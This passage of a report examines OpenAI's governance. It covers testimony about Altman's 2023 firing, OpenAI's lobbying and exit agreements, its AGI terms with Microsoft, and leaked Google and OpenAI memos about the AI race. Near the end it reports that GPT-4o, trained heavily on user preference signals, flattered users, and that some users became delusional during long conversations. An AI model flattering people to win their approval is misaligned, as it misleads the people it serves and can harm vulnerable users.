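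She had made similar complaints in writing on 30 September 2022 and apparently shown them to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She also wrote that OpenAI's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and described Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". This document is stronger evidence than most of the testimony because she wrote it more than a year before the firing, for the person it criticised.

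| Allegation about Altman | Who makes it and how they know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He misreported legal advice on a safety review | Murati, who spoke to both Altman and Kwon | Her testimony; screenshots in Sutskever's memo |
| He didn't tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner and Zilis, as directors at the time | Their testimony |
| He wasn't candid about his interest in the startup fund | Toner, as a director | Her testimony |
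| He misquoted a director in order to remove Toner | Toner, describing what Altman told Sutskever and the other director's denial | Her testimony |
| He told two researchers conflicting things | Sutskever, as one of the two | His memo and testimony |
| He undermined Murati and set executives against each other | Murati, from experience; Sutskever, largely from her | Her 2022 complaints; the memo |
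| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar behaviour | Sutskever, from Murati, who was relaying Lightcap | The memo |

Most of the complaints are about Altman's candour and management. Only the first allegation concerns a safety procedure, and the complaint is that he said something false about it.

The directors had a reasonable argument that candour was a safety issue, because the board couldn't put the mission ahead of the business if it learned about products from Twitter. McCauley testified that she doubted the board had meaningful oversight just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". At the trial, Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to 97.9 WEVE. The argument justifies firing a chief executive before anything dangerous happens, but it doesn't establish that Altman had hidden anything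 dangerous.

Sutskever no longer seemed to expect much better from anyone else. In his deposition he said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that it would be "very hard for someone who would be described as a saint to make it". He compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians.

### Murati's change of side

The directors handled the firing badly, according to testimony from two of them. Toner acknowledged that they hadn't let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled either man's personnel file, or asked Microsoft for its views. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

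Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts in the 14 hours from Sunday evening to Monday morning, while the board was deciding whether to take him back. At about 2:30 am, Altman asked whether things looked good or bad and said Nadella was anxious. "Directionally very bad," she answered. "Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". Altman asked what would make it better and wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

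When Altman asked whether to send the board the employees' letter, Murati replied that it wouldn't matter. She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want Altman's "hand on agi". This is the clearest sign in the messages that the directors were thinking about who would control AGI, though it is Murati's paraphrase. It fits Sutskever's testimony that when executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me". He testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

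Murati was the first to sign the employee letter. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could consistently believe that Altman was deceptive and that firing him without warning would wreck the company. But the employees who saw her name at the top didn't know that her complaints had helped cause the firing. Toner was bitter about this, saying that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and hadn't realised "that she was the wind".

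### The talks with Anthropic

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He joined a call with Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* opens with that excitement. Sutskever said the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

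Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors being much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner was less enthusiastic in her own testimony. She confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

In her questions, Eddy connected Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, where Toner had once worked, and Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. She seemed to suggest that the directors had fired Altman to help a competitor. The connections are real, but the timing weakens that suggestion. Sutskever said that the proposal came after the firing, and that he had heard only speculation about Anthropic approaching individual directors. The directors had just lost a chief executive and were about to lose most of their staff, so they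 had an obvious reason to look for a partner.

### Nadella's testimony

Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that the board's handling of the firing was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", Courthouse News reported. He said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and suggested there may have been "jealousies". The suggestion of jealousy is a guess, since he wasn't present for the events the directors complained about. His testimony is better evidence that the directors explained little, even to OpenAI's main backer.

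By 18 November, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to California Insider. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Text messages between Altman and Murati suggest Nadella was still closely involved. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept, and that they needed to prepare "plan b". Murati told Altman she was hoping Nadella could "help undo this". Whether or not Nadella demanded anything, the offer to employ anyone who left put heavy pressure on the directors.

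Lawyers also asked Nadella about his public remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He said he had been reassuring customers that Microsoft had the computing power and products to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Zilis took the remark as a claim of complete control and called it "terrifying". Nadella's explanation fits the circumstances, but if Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI, the nonprofit's board had much less power over the technology than its legal position implied.

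### Altman's answers

Altman testified that the firing had completely shocked him. Lopatto (2026) reported that he told the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that "this is a terrible way to execute it". When The Verge had earlier asked him why the board lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them." Musk's lawyers also pressed him on the wider charge, and Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes him facing claims that he is a prolific liar. His criticism of the board's method is well supported, since Sutskever and Murati agree with it. But neither that criticism nor his answer to The Verge addresses the startup fund or what he told Murati about the safety review.

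### Amodei's notes and the law firm's review

Sutskever wasn't the only senior figure at OpenAI to compile a record of Altman's conduct. In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. The reporters discussed it in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and some directors saw them as proof against Altman. Sutskever's memo reached the board. It is less clear whether the directors had read Amodei's notes when they fired Altman, and most readers know the notes only through the reporters' account.

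Amodei left well before 2023, so what he wrote while at OpenAI can't confirm the allegations about GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT. It could show that people made similar complaints earlier, and that not all of them started with Murati. But Amodei was in a power struggle of his own. According to Sutskever, he had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever didn't know the exact conditions but thought they were unfair, and in his memo he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

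After Altman's return, a special committee of the board investigated the firing. Its members were Bret Taylor, now OpenAI's chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Both had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in seeing the settlement last. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever. He testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but that he was "too removed" from the process to judge the integrity of the investigation.

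Zilis testified, in substance, that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened, which she found "more concerning than anything else." She is close to Musk and was no longer a director by then, so she isn't a neutral judge of the review. But if the firm's evidence stays private, outsiders can't compare it with the testimony. Murati, who stayed at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the problems continued after Altman came back. She said he put off controversial decisions or didn't make them at all, and told people what they wanted to hear.

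## OpenAI's public promises compared with its leaked documents

Altman's colleagues judged his candour by what he told them inside the company. OpenAI also made promises to lawmakers, employees and the public, and outsiders can now compare several of those promises with the company's documents. Some of the documents leaked, and others came out through court filings or freedom-of-information requests.

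### The lobbying paper on the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". He then toured world capitals, calling for global regulation. On 20 June, TIME magazine published a seven-page White Paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous September. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents TIME had requested from the European Commission.

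The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which puts strict requirements, including transparency and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of its language model, though it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the strictest requirements should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task, not on the company that built it.

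OpenAI asked for several specific changes.

- It wanted to scrap an amendment covering AI that produces text or images that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". The amendment would have made such systems high risk, and OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
- It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to choose from.
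- It wanted permission to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess it first.

The last request could have made systems safer, but the other two would mainly have reduced OpenAI's obligations. OpenAI also described its precautions as "industry-leading" and seemed to suggest that these should keep its models out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, told Perrigo that this amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

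OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft law had changed a great deal since. By the tests set out earlier, the paper doesn't contradict what Altman told Congress. He was talking about licences for the most powerful systems, while the paper was about how to classify GPT-3 and similar models. The paper also came eight months before his testimony, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. Altman was open about his dislike of the EU's draft, too. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He later withdrew that warning.

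The paper is still awkward for Altman. In 2015 he told Musk that their lab would "aggressively support" all regulation, but when officials wrote detailed rules that would bind OpenAI, the company tried to narrow them. A licensing agency that doesn't exist yet is easier to support, because nobody has worked out what it would require of the companies it licenses.

The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It created a separate category for "foundation models", large AI systems trained on huge amounts of data, with fewer duties than high-risk systems. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group. But bigger companies were lobbying in the same direction, so nobody can tell from the paper how much difference OpenAI made. Developers of foundation models, including OpenAI, would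 still have to assess risks and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material.

### The exit agreements

After several prominent people left OpenAI in May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox noticed that former employees weren't talking. She found that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quoted her report on 17 May. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that was probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed.

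Altman responded the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", according to Business Insider. He apologised for the clause and said that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made Altman's claim that he hadn't known harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Several passages in them gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back from former employees. Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

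His signature proves that he approved the papers, but not that he read those passages, because chief executives sign many long legal documents that their lawyers prepare. "This" in his apology is also ambiguous. He may have meant that he didn't know the clause existed, or that he didn't know staff were using it to make people sign. His signature is evidence mainly against the first meaning.

The evidence against Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is stronger. He signed a separation letter that told a departing employee in plain language to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", meaning their equity. In a message to employees, which Hasnain quotes from Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago." He took responsibility for how long it had gone unnoticed. If his timing is right, some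 people at OpenAI knew about the problem for weeks before Vox reported it.

OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. It also said it was releasing former employees from their promises not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. In April 2025 twelve former employees submitted a brief in *Musk v. Altman*, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of OpenAI. Under the old terms, anyone who had signed an exit agreement would have risked their equity by submitting such a brief.

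Former staff are often the best source on whether a company keeps its promises, but before May 2024 the agreements gave OpenAI's former staff a strong financial reason to say nothing. Their silence was therefore not evidence that they were satisfied.

### Who could declare AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI told the public that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. AGI would stay outside the deal, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

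OpenAI's private contract with Microsoft defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's public Charter. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the 36-page agreement, which became public as a trial exhibit. The agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft added a condition to their AGI clause without announcing it. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The Information revealed the condition in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes that report.

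The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition of AGI, so the common claim that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as $100 billion in profit is slightly wrong. A hugely profitable product that couldn't do most human work would not have counted. In the wording Willison quotes, a system also needed only the ability to earn the money. OpenAI could in principle have reached AGI before making any profit, though it would have needed some way to prove what the system could earn.

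The condition protected Microsoft against the board declaring AGI early to get out of the contract. It is less clear how much power the board lost. A system that outperformed people at most paid work could surely earn $100 billion, so in a clear case the test would have changed little. It would have mattered much more if the directors thought a system was too dangerous to sell, which is the kind of case in which a nonprofit board was supposed to be most useful. They would then have had to show that the system could earn $100 billion even though they didn't intend to sell it, and Microsoft could have disputed their estimate.

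By the earlier tests, this was an important omission. OpenAI had told the public that its board would make the decision, but only investors heard about the new condition. The evidence is weaker than for the 2019 definition, though, because it comes from a news report about investor documents, not the contract itself.

Reports also conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the board's power was already almost useless. But in June 2025 Microsoft was asking OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI was refusing, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). At least one of the companies therefore probably thought the clause still mattered.

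They have since replaced the terms twice.

| Terms | What counted as AGI and who decided | What AGI meant for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | The Charter's definition, with OpenAI's board deciding | Its licence did not cover AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | The system also had to be able to earn early investors about $100 billion | The same loss, but only once a system met the profit test |
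| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | It loses exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but keeps rights to models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | The announced terms contain no AGI test | It has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and receives payments through 2030, whatever OpenAI builds |

Under the October 2025 terms, outlined in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI, because its payments to Microsoft would then stop, but only if the panel agreed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end when the panel agreed or after 2030, whichever came first. In return, Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

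OpenAI (2026) announced the next change on 27 April 2026, the day jury selection began in Musk's case. Its payments to Microsoft would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Their inference is reasonable, but OpenAI didn't mention AGI in the announcement or explain what had happened to the rule on research methods.

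OpenAI has dropped its original promise to license only technology that fell short of AGI. Since October 2025 Microsoft's rights have included models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that OpenAI didn't describe. OpenAI made this change in public, unlike the one in 2023.

### Microsoft's hold on the nonprofit

The board's right to declare AGI mattered only to the extent that the board was independent of Microsoft. Court documents released in January 2026 suggest that it was less independent than OpenAI's public description of a nonprofit in control implied. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of these documents, many of which Musk's lawyers had chosen to support his case.

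According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as changing the company's structure or merging it with another. These decisions needed approval from investors who had supplied a majority of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85 percent, so it could block any of them by itself. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but also that the approval rights covered the 2025 restructuring, which therefore couldn't go ahead without Microsoft. Investors commonly ask for this kind of veto, which didn't let Microsoft tell the nonprofit what to do.

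Microsoft had more direct influence during the negotiations over Altman's return in November 2023. Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft didn't want a seat on OpenAI's board, but Altman was privately asking him about possible directors. Altman wrote of one candidate, "Would [redacted] be ok with you?" and Nadella answered, "No." Microsoft's Kevin Scott gave someone a "strong strong no".

GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto", which is a little too strong, because Larry Summers joined the board even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on him. But Altman was letting Microsoft comment on the choice of new directors, who would have the power to declare AGI and cut Microsoft off. He was also helping to choose the people who would investigate his own firing.

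Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted another of OpenAI's public safeguards, the limit on investors' profits. In July 2019 she told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her opinion is credible because she was working out what the deal was worth to Microsoft and had no reason to belittle OpenAI's principles to Nadella.

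In February 2021, during talks about a further investment, Altman wrote in an email to Microsoft that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". OpenAI had promised in 2019 to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, and the email reverses that order. But it is weaker evidence, because Altman was writing to an investor whose money he wanted. The $100 million revenue goal that Murati raised in her 2022 complaints is more telling, because it concerns what he told his own staff. She testified that he had said it was important to reach the goal so that Microsoft would keep investing.

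## Leaked memos about competition at OpenAI and Google

Altman's $100 million revenue goal came out in court testimony. The table compares five documents that people at Google and OpenAI wrote for their colleagues, all of which leaked within days or weeks.

| Document | Writer | Readers | What the writer wanted | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's "code red", December 2022 | Google's management, though Pichai denies issuing it | Google staff | More people working on AI products | Trust and Safety staff among those moved |
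| "We Have No Moat", April 2023 | Luke Sernau, a senior engineer | Colleagues at Google | Free release of small models | An argument that restricting access no longer prevents misuse |
| Note on the "final race", February 2025 | Sergey Brin, co-founder and board member | Hundreds of AI researchers | Longer hours and faster work | A complaint about too many filters |
| Message on Google's gains, November 2025 | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI staff | Continued focus on superintelligence | None in the published quotations |
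| OpenAI's "code red", 1 December 2025 | Sam Altman, chief executive | The whole company | A better ChatGPT, with other projects delayed | None in the published quotations, though one order carried a known risk |

### Google's alarm over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Pichai had upended the work of many groups to respond. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference in May. One executive described the effort as make or break for the company.

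Google was worried that chatbots could hurt its business. More than 80 percent of its revenue came from advertising, and someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. But Grant and Metz thought the company might hesitate to put a chatbot at the centre of its search engine, because it could reduce ad revenue and because chatbots mix fiction with fact and can produce hate speech.

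Moving Trust and Safety staff could have made the new products safer by putting cautious people on the teams that built them, but it could also have left fewer people to check those products independently. Google's later plans suggest that speed mattered more than safety. By January 2023 it planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, according to a slide presentation described in a New York Times report that Slashdot (2023) quoted. In the presentation, Google also proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.

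SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) noted that Google's executives were still publicly cautious about adding new AI features that December. The following March, Pichai said, "I did not issue a code red," as quoted by Search Engine Journal. He added that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and he confirmed that he was asking teams to move urgently.

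In the same interview he promised that Google would "be bold and ship things" but would be "very responsible" about it. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) reported this along with Google's new fast-track process for reviewing AI projects. A faster review isn't necessarily a worse one. But the plan to accept more risk indicates how Google would choose when being bold conflicted with being responsible, which his promise doesn't.

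### The "no moat" argument

A few days after that interview, Luke Sernau posted a paper inside Google titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which argued that neither company could win the race they were in. Fortune (2023) identified him as the author. "Moat" is Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. An anonymous person shared the paper on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis republished it on 4 May.

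Sernau's memo was never Google's policy. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, introduced it as "only the opinion of a Google employee" and said they disagreed with it. Sernau was trying to change Google's strategy, so the memo is better evidence of what the company wasn't doing than of what it planned.

His argument went roughly as follows.

1. Outsiders already had a capable model. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone leaked its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
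2. They could improve it cheaply, for about $100 at a time.
3. Their improvements would add up, while a company that retrained a giant model from scratch would have to throw its earlier improvements away.
4. Google couldn't keep its methods secret, because its researchers kept leaving for other companies.
5. Customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

The second step depends on a technique called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves these tables unchanged and trains a small correction to each one, formed by multiplying two much thinner tables. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, all of which would have to be adjusted without LoRA. With two thin tables of 4,096 by 8, LoRA adjusts only 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Sernau wrote that the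 reduction could reach a factor of several thousand.

He recommended that Google publish the weights of its small models and let outsiders build on them, much as it had done with its Chrome browser and Android phone software. He reasoned that whoever owned the platform would benefit from everyone else's work, and he thought Meta was already doing so by accident.

Sernau's evidence came mostly from chatbots that universities had built in a few weeks. Vicuna cost $300 to train and supposedly matched Google's chatbot, Bard, although he admitted the method of comparison was "suspect". People testing another chatbot, Koala, preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. But Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT and was built on a model that Meta had paid to train. The results showed that outsiders could cheaply adapt and imitate a leading company's work, which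 is much easier than overtaking the company.

Sernau thought outsiders no longer depended on LLaMA, because Cerebras, a chip start-up OpenAI had once considered buying, had released models trained from scratch. But those models used GPT-3's design, which was almost three years old.

### How the forecast turned out

Sernau predicted that open models, whose weights anyone can download, "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance. Three years later, in May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were still four months behind the best closed ones (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Sernau gave no date, so his forecast could still come true. The short lag supports his claim that companies can't protect a technical lead for long.

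A lag measured in months can be misleading, though, because a model can fall far behind in four months if the leaders are improving quickly.

His commercial prediction was less accurate. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, citing TIME, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Customers were paying this much for restricted models even though free ones were only months behind. Sernau could reply that a model four months behind isn't comparable, but that would mean a small lead is worth a great deal, and he had told Google that its slight edge in quality wouldn't protect it. Customers may also be paying for convenience and support.

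He had less to say about safety. He listed "Responsible Release" among the problems that open-source developers had already dealt with, and described it as "obviated" instead of solved. He called the companies' control over their own models "a fiction" because anyone who wanted to misuse a language model could download an unrestricted one. Withholding a model does achieve little if equally dangerous ones are free, but a company's newest and most capable model has no free equivalent until someone else releases one. If every developer expects the others to release their models, they may all do so and make the expectation come true. Altman's 2015 claim that nobody could stop AI had a similar weakness.

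Google was already admitting in public that it was behind. In the March interview, Pichai compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. Sernau made the more unusual claim that OpenAI, though ahead, wouldn't win either.

### Brin's "final race to AGI"

In late February 2025 Brin sent a note to researchers working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The Verge published the full text in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. "The final race to AGI is afoot," Brin wrote, and Google would have to "turbocharge" its efforts to win. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". He added that people who did the bare minimum could demoralize everyone else.

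Brin's only formal role was his seat on the board, while Hassabis ran the laboratory. Fortune reported that Brin's note didn't change Google's official policy of at least three days a week in the office, so it was advice from a very powerful colleague.

Brin wrote that "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself", at first probably with a lot of human help. He concluded that Google's AI had to get better at writing Google's own code. In 2016 Sutskever had treated a very fast takeoff as a danger serious enough to justify secrecy. Brin may have had a slower process in mind, but he presented self-improvement as the way to win and didn't mention how anyone would control it.

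Brin also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and that the company "can't keep building nanny products". The Verge took this as an apparent push to remove Gemini's guardrails. His complaint may have been narrower, because Google's filters had gone badly wrong the year before. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) recounts that Google, in trying to prevent toxic images, had produced a model that drew black Vikings and Nazis. But Brin didn't distinguish between filters that block harmless requests and filters that block dangerous ones, and a researcher under pressure to move faster could easily remove both.

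Google's interest in AGI was already public. 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’* notes that Hassabis had called building AGI DeepMind's goal at a conference in May 2024. Three months after the note, Brin declared at the same annual event that Google would build the first AGI, according to VentureBeat. By the tests set out earlier, his private and public statements about the race match.

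He wrote to DeepMind's staff again in 2026, according to the newsletter Savvy Monk, which relied on The Information. He apparently conceded that Google had fallen behind in coding, though in public the company was emphasising its progress. Google could have been improving quickly and still trailing a competitor. The second memo fits the first, in which he had written that "code matters most".

### Altman's two messages in late 2025

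Google had caught up with OpenAI by November 2025. After Google developed Gemini 3, Altman warned OpenAI's staff that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". According to The Decoder's summary of a report in The Information, he praised Google's recent work, especially in pre-training, where OpenAI had reportedly struggled. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data.

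Altman told staff that OpenAI would catch up but should keep making "very ambitious bets" even if it fell "temporarily behind in the current regime". He called it "critically important" for most of the research team to stay focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

On Monday 1 December, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a code red and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI would delay advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*. It would also pause side projects such as Sora, its video generator, for eight weeks.

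Some reports confuse the two messages. Kahn and colleagues attribute the phrase "rough vibes" to the code red memo, but The Decoder places it in the earlier one. The difference matters because Altman's emphasis had changed. In November he asked researchers to keep working on superintelligence through "short-term competitive pressure", and within weeks he was moving resources to a consumer product because of that pressure. OpenAI could follow both orders if different people carried them out, and a spokeswoman for the company denied any conflict between them. But in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) saw Altman taking sides in a long dispute between researchers and executives who wanted more resources for ChatGPT.

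A week after the memo, Altman told journalists at a lunch that OpenAI's real battle would be with Apple, over the devices people use AI on. He may have believed this about the long run, but it was also convenient to say while his whole company was responding to Google.

### User signals and the release of GPT-5.2

Altman wanted ChatGPT to improve through "better use of user signals", such as records of which answers people prefer. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day, recorded which ones they chose, and trained its models to produce more answers like those. Altman cited a high ranking on LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. Visitors to that site also vote between two answers, so the same training raises a model's score there.

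OpenAI had relied heavily on user signals to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, and people often prefer answers that flatter them. Early versions trained this way improved little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Some employees had warned that relying too much on user signals could make a model unsafe. By spring 2025, some users had become delusional or manic during long conversations with GPT-4o, and families later sued. OpenAI and others say it isn't clear how far the chatbot caused these illnesses.

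OpenAI declared a "code orange" over the flattery problem that spring, and said it had since limited the influence of user feedback on training. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. But to beat a competitor, he was ordering wider use of a method whose dangers his staff had pointed out. This is a more concrete safety concern than anything in his warnings about Google.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Executives told reporters that the model was not a response to Gemini 3 and had been in development for many months, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped but wasn't why the model was coming out that week. Yet The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the launch up from later in December to answer Google, as iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2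 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025) recounts. OpenAI could have worked on the model for months and still changed the date at the last minute, but if The Verge's sources were right, Simo's statement about the timing was misleading.

The effect on testing is harder to establish. According to the Journal, some employees asked for a later release so that they could improve the model, and executives overruled them, but nobody in these reports claims that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Fortune (2025) reported that outside customers, including the legal AI company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, had been trying the model for several weeks, which means it was probably finished before the code red. Such customers can find out whether a model is useful for their work, but their trials don't replace checks on whether it could cause harm.

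### What executives believe and what they tell staff

Altman probably didn't expect his code red memo to stay private, and news of it was out within a day. In early 2025, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the company had just fired more than 20 people for leaking, and someone leaked his remarks to The Verge. He said some leakers think they are helping the company by giving the press one more piece of context that would lead to a kinder story. An executive can write a memo with that kind of leak in mind.

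Simo described the code red as a way "to really signal to the company" where to put its resources. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared several before, and that it does so when it wants a "focusing effort" on one topic. Kahn and colleagues report that earlier targets included the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Altman had a reason to sound alarmed even if he wasn't, because he had 3,200 employees to redirect. His tone is therefore weak evidence that he was afraid.

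The delays are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed, because they were expensive. OpenAI had been counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030, and it put both off to work on ChatGPT. Its leaders must have thought the product was in real trouble, or at least that improving it was worth more than the postponed revenue. Altman's call for researchers to stay focused on superintelligence is weaker evidence. He may have meant it, but he also needed to keep researchers who might leave if they thought OpenAI was becoming an ordinary consumer company.

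Altman's private admission about pre-training was awkward for a company that depended on investors' confidence. Nine months later, in August 2026, he said much the same thing publicly, telling TIME that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", as quoted by eWeek. By then OpenAI was winding down Sora altogether. Altman was more willing to admit the problem once he could present it as a mistake that OpenAI was correcting.

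## What antitrust and copyright cases showed about Microsoft, Google and Meta

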